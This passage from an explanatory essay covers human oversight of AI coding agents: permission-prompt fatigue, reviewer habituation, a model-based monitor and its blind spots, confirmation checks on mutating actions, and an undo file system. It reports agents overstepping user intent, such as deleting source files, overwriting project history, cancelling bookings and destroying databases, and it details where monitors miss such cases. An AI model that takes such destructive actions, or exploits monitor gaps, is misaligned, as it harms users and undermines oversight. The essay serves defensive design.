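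In a survey of 16 users reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the requests go away. With many tools, that choice approves every later use of the tool, including harmful ones. The paper's system limits the approval to a specific boundary, so a hasty click permits less.

Fatigue may also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects. They sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the first tenth with the last:

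| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents got better, since their developers updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Better code could also explain why reviewers wrote fewer comments, because it gives them less to comment on, though Yu and colleagues argue otherwise. They also found that approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, which rules out a general drop in standards but fits both habituation and better agents.

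Even if agents improve, their remaining errors may be harder to catch. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one because people become complacent. A reviewer who has approved 200 good changes has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

### A separate program as the monitor

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, called auto mode, gives the decision to another language model. It works in stages:

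1. Actions that only read information, and edits inside the project, mostly run without a check.
2. For anything else, a fast filter decides whether the action might be dangerous, and it is deliberately quick to object.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

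The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. It therefore compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do, much as Norman's monitor compares an intention with an act. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the checker to a bad decision.

In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that people had approved and missed only six that people had rejected. Unlike the testers, it did no worse late in a session.

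The check does less well on subtler cases. In tests described in Anthropic's March report, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly allow the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

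Hiding the tool results also has a drawback. In the Windows junctions case, the checker would have seen a script that deleted an old copy of the project, which was part of the task. It would not have seen the folder listing that labelled the junctions, and it might well have approved the script. Anthropic has since begun to give the checker some facts about the current state, such as whether a project contains unsaved changes that a command would discard.

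Other checks are mainly meant to catch harmful requests and hidden instructions from attackers. *ToolSafe* (2026) trained a separate model to inspect each tool call before it runs, which cut harmful calls by 65 per cent on average. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the agent makes a plan, checks it for safety and then acts or refuses, which cut harmful actions by up to half. Self-checking may work less well against capture errors, because the habit that produced the action could also affect the check. A separate model trained on similar data might share the habit, but it would not be in the middle of carrying out the task.

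### Checking only the steps that change something

If people can attend to only a few prompts, those prompts should concern the steps that matter most. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in tests where an agent handles requests from airline or shop customers. They define a decisive deviation as the extra action at the first point where a successful run and a failed run of the same task differ.

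This definition assumes that the first difference caused the failure, though a later error could have done so. To test their idea on many runs, Cuadron and colleagues used a simpler measure. They counted the mutating actions in each run, such as cancelling a booking, and took the difference from the number in a successful run:

deviation = |mutating actions in this run − mutating actions in the successful run|

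They calculated the deviation for other actions in the same way, then estimated how much each additional unit of deviation reduced the odds of success:

| Model | Airline, mutating | Airline, other | Shop, mutating | Shop, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

The largest reductions were therefore 96 per cent in the airline tasks and 92 per cent in the shop tasks, although the paper's abstract gives them the other way round. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success, its odds are 4 to 1. A 96 per cent reduction cuts them to 0.16 to 1, or a chance of about 14 per cent. A 19 per cent reduction cuts them to 3.24 to 1, or about 76 per cent.

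Part of this result is true almost by definition. If a customer needs two bookings changed and the agent changes only one, it has failed, whereas an extra search usually does no harm. The measure also misses description errors. An agent that cancels the wrong booking instead of the right one still made the correct number of cancellations, so its deviation is zero. The figures support paying special attention to mutating actions, but they don't show what kind of error the agents made.

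Mutating actions made up only 14 to 18 per cent of all steps, so a check on each one interrupts about one step in six. The SABER system works like this:

1. A helper model decides whether the agent's next action is mutating. If not, the action runs.
2. If it is, the helper inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules into the agent's reasoning.
3. The helper describes the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it.
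4. The agent carries out the action or revises it, depending on the answer.

The helper also summarises older parts of the conversation and brings back only those relevant to the current request. In one example, a customer asks to change a cheap ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow. Without the check, the agent cancels the booking instead, whereas with it the customer learns of the plan in time and decides to keep the flight unchanged.

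SABER's gains were largest for the weakest model. Cuadron and colleagues corrected errors in the original tests before making this comparison:

| Model | Airline without SABER | Airline with SABER | Shop without SABER | Shop with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

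A language model playing the customer gave the confirmations. It had the customer's goals and wasn't subject to fatigue, so the results show what confirmation could achieve with an attentive user, not what would happen with Anthropic's testers, who rejected only one dangerous command in seven.

The reminder is more promising because it doesn't depend on a person. With Qwen3-Thinking, reminders without confirmations raised success from 58 to 68 per cent in the airline tasks and from 67 to 81 per cent in the shop tasks. Confirmations without reminders did about equally well. Using both raised the airline score to 79 per cent, but the shop score was 78 per cent, slightly below either alone. These versions also summarised older parts of the conversation, which may account for some of the gain. The results are still some evidence that restating the rules just before a risky step helps an agent,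 at least in conversations of up to 30 turns.

### A file system that holds changes back

Checks before an action have to predict its effects, which is difficult when the command runs a script that nobody has read. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, lets the command run and shows the effects before they become permanent:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS writes any changes to a separate store and leaves the user's real files alone. The agent sees the files as if the changes had happened.
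2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

This makes it safe to detect an error from its outcome. If an agent ran `rm -rf ~` under YoloFS, the home directory would appear to vanish, but the real files would remain until the user approved the deletion. Git offers weaker protection because it usually doesn't track every file, and it keeps its history in a folder that the agent can damage, as happened in the junction case.

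Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program that should only check the code for faults also deleted two source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but accepted them. One script copied a project to a staging folder and then deleted the original source code. The agent noted the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of the process. A list of effects helps only if the agent recognises that one of them is wrong, so it should work better against slips than against mistakes based on a false belief. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three tasks.

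The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot. The damage also came from someone else's script, and an agent might be slower to question changes that resulted from its own plan.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Codex also needed the user 0.4 times, because it ran commands in a restricted area first and asked only when a command had to leave that area.

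These counts include only moments when the agent could not continue without the user, so they exclude the final review. Users may pay more attention to one review of a whole session than to dozens of prompts, as they do with plans. But such a review also resembles code review, and the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied approved more and commented less over time. Someone who has committed the agent's changes every evening for a month could commit the deletion of a folder out of habit.

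### What undo cannot reverse

Undo can't reverse the disclosure of a file's contents. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, the owner has to change the password. YoloFS therefore controls access to sensitive files. If a command tries to read a private key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user whether to allow access to that particular file. The user's answer can become a rule that applies to every later command, however the agent words it.

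YoloFS also can't reverse changes on other computers. The PocketOS and Prisma deletions destroyed databases at hosting companies, and a snapshot of the developer's files would not have brought them back. Each company would have needed a copy that the same command could not delete. Emails and payments are even harder to reverse, because the recipient may already have acted on them. A harness could hold an email for a few minutes before sending it, but this helps only if someone notices the error in that time.

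Even for files, recovery often fails without such preparation. Among the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss, and another 29 per cent involved damage that took the user substantial work to repair.

Permission requests rarely tell the user whether they could recover from the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should include this information. A harness could also stop asking about actions that it can reverse. For a permanent action, such as deleting a live database, it could make the user type the database's name, as the doctors typed their patients' initials. The harness should rarely require this, because typing would become a habit too if every command required it.
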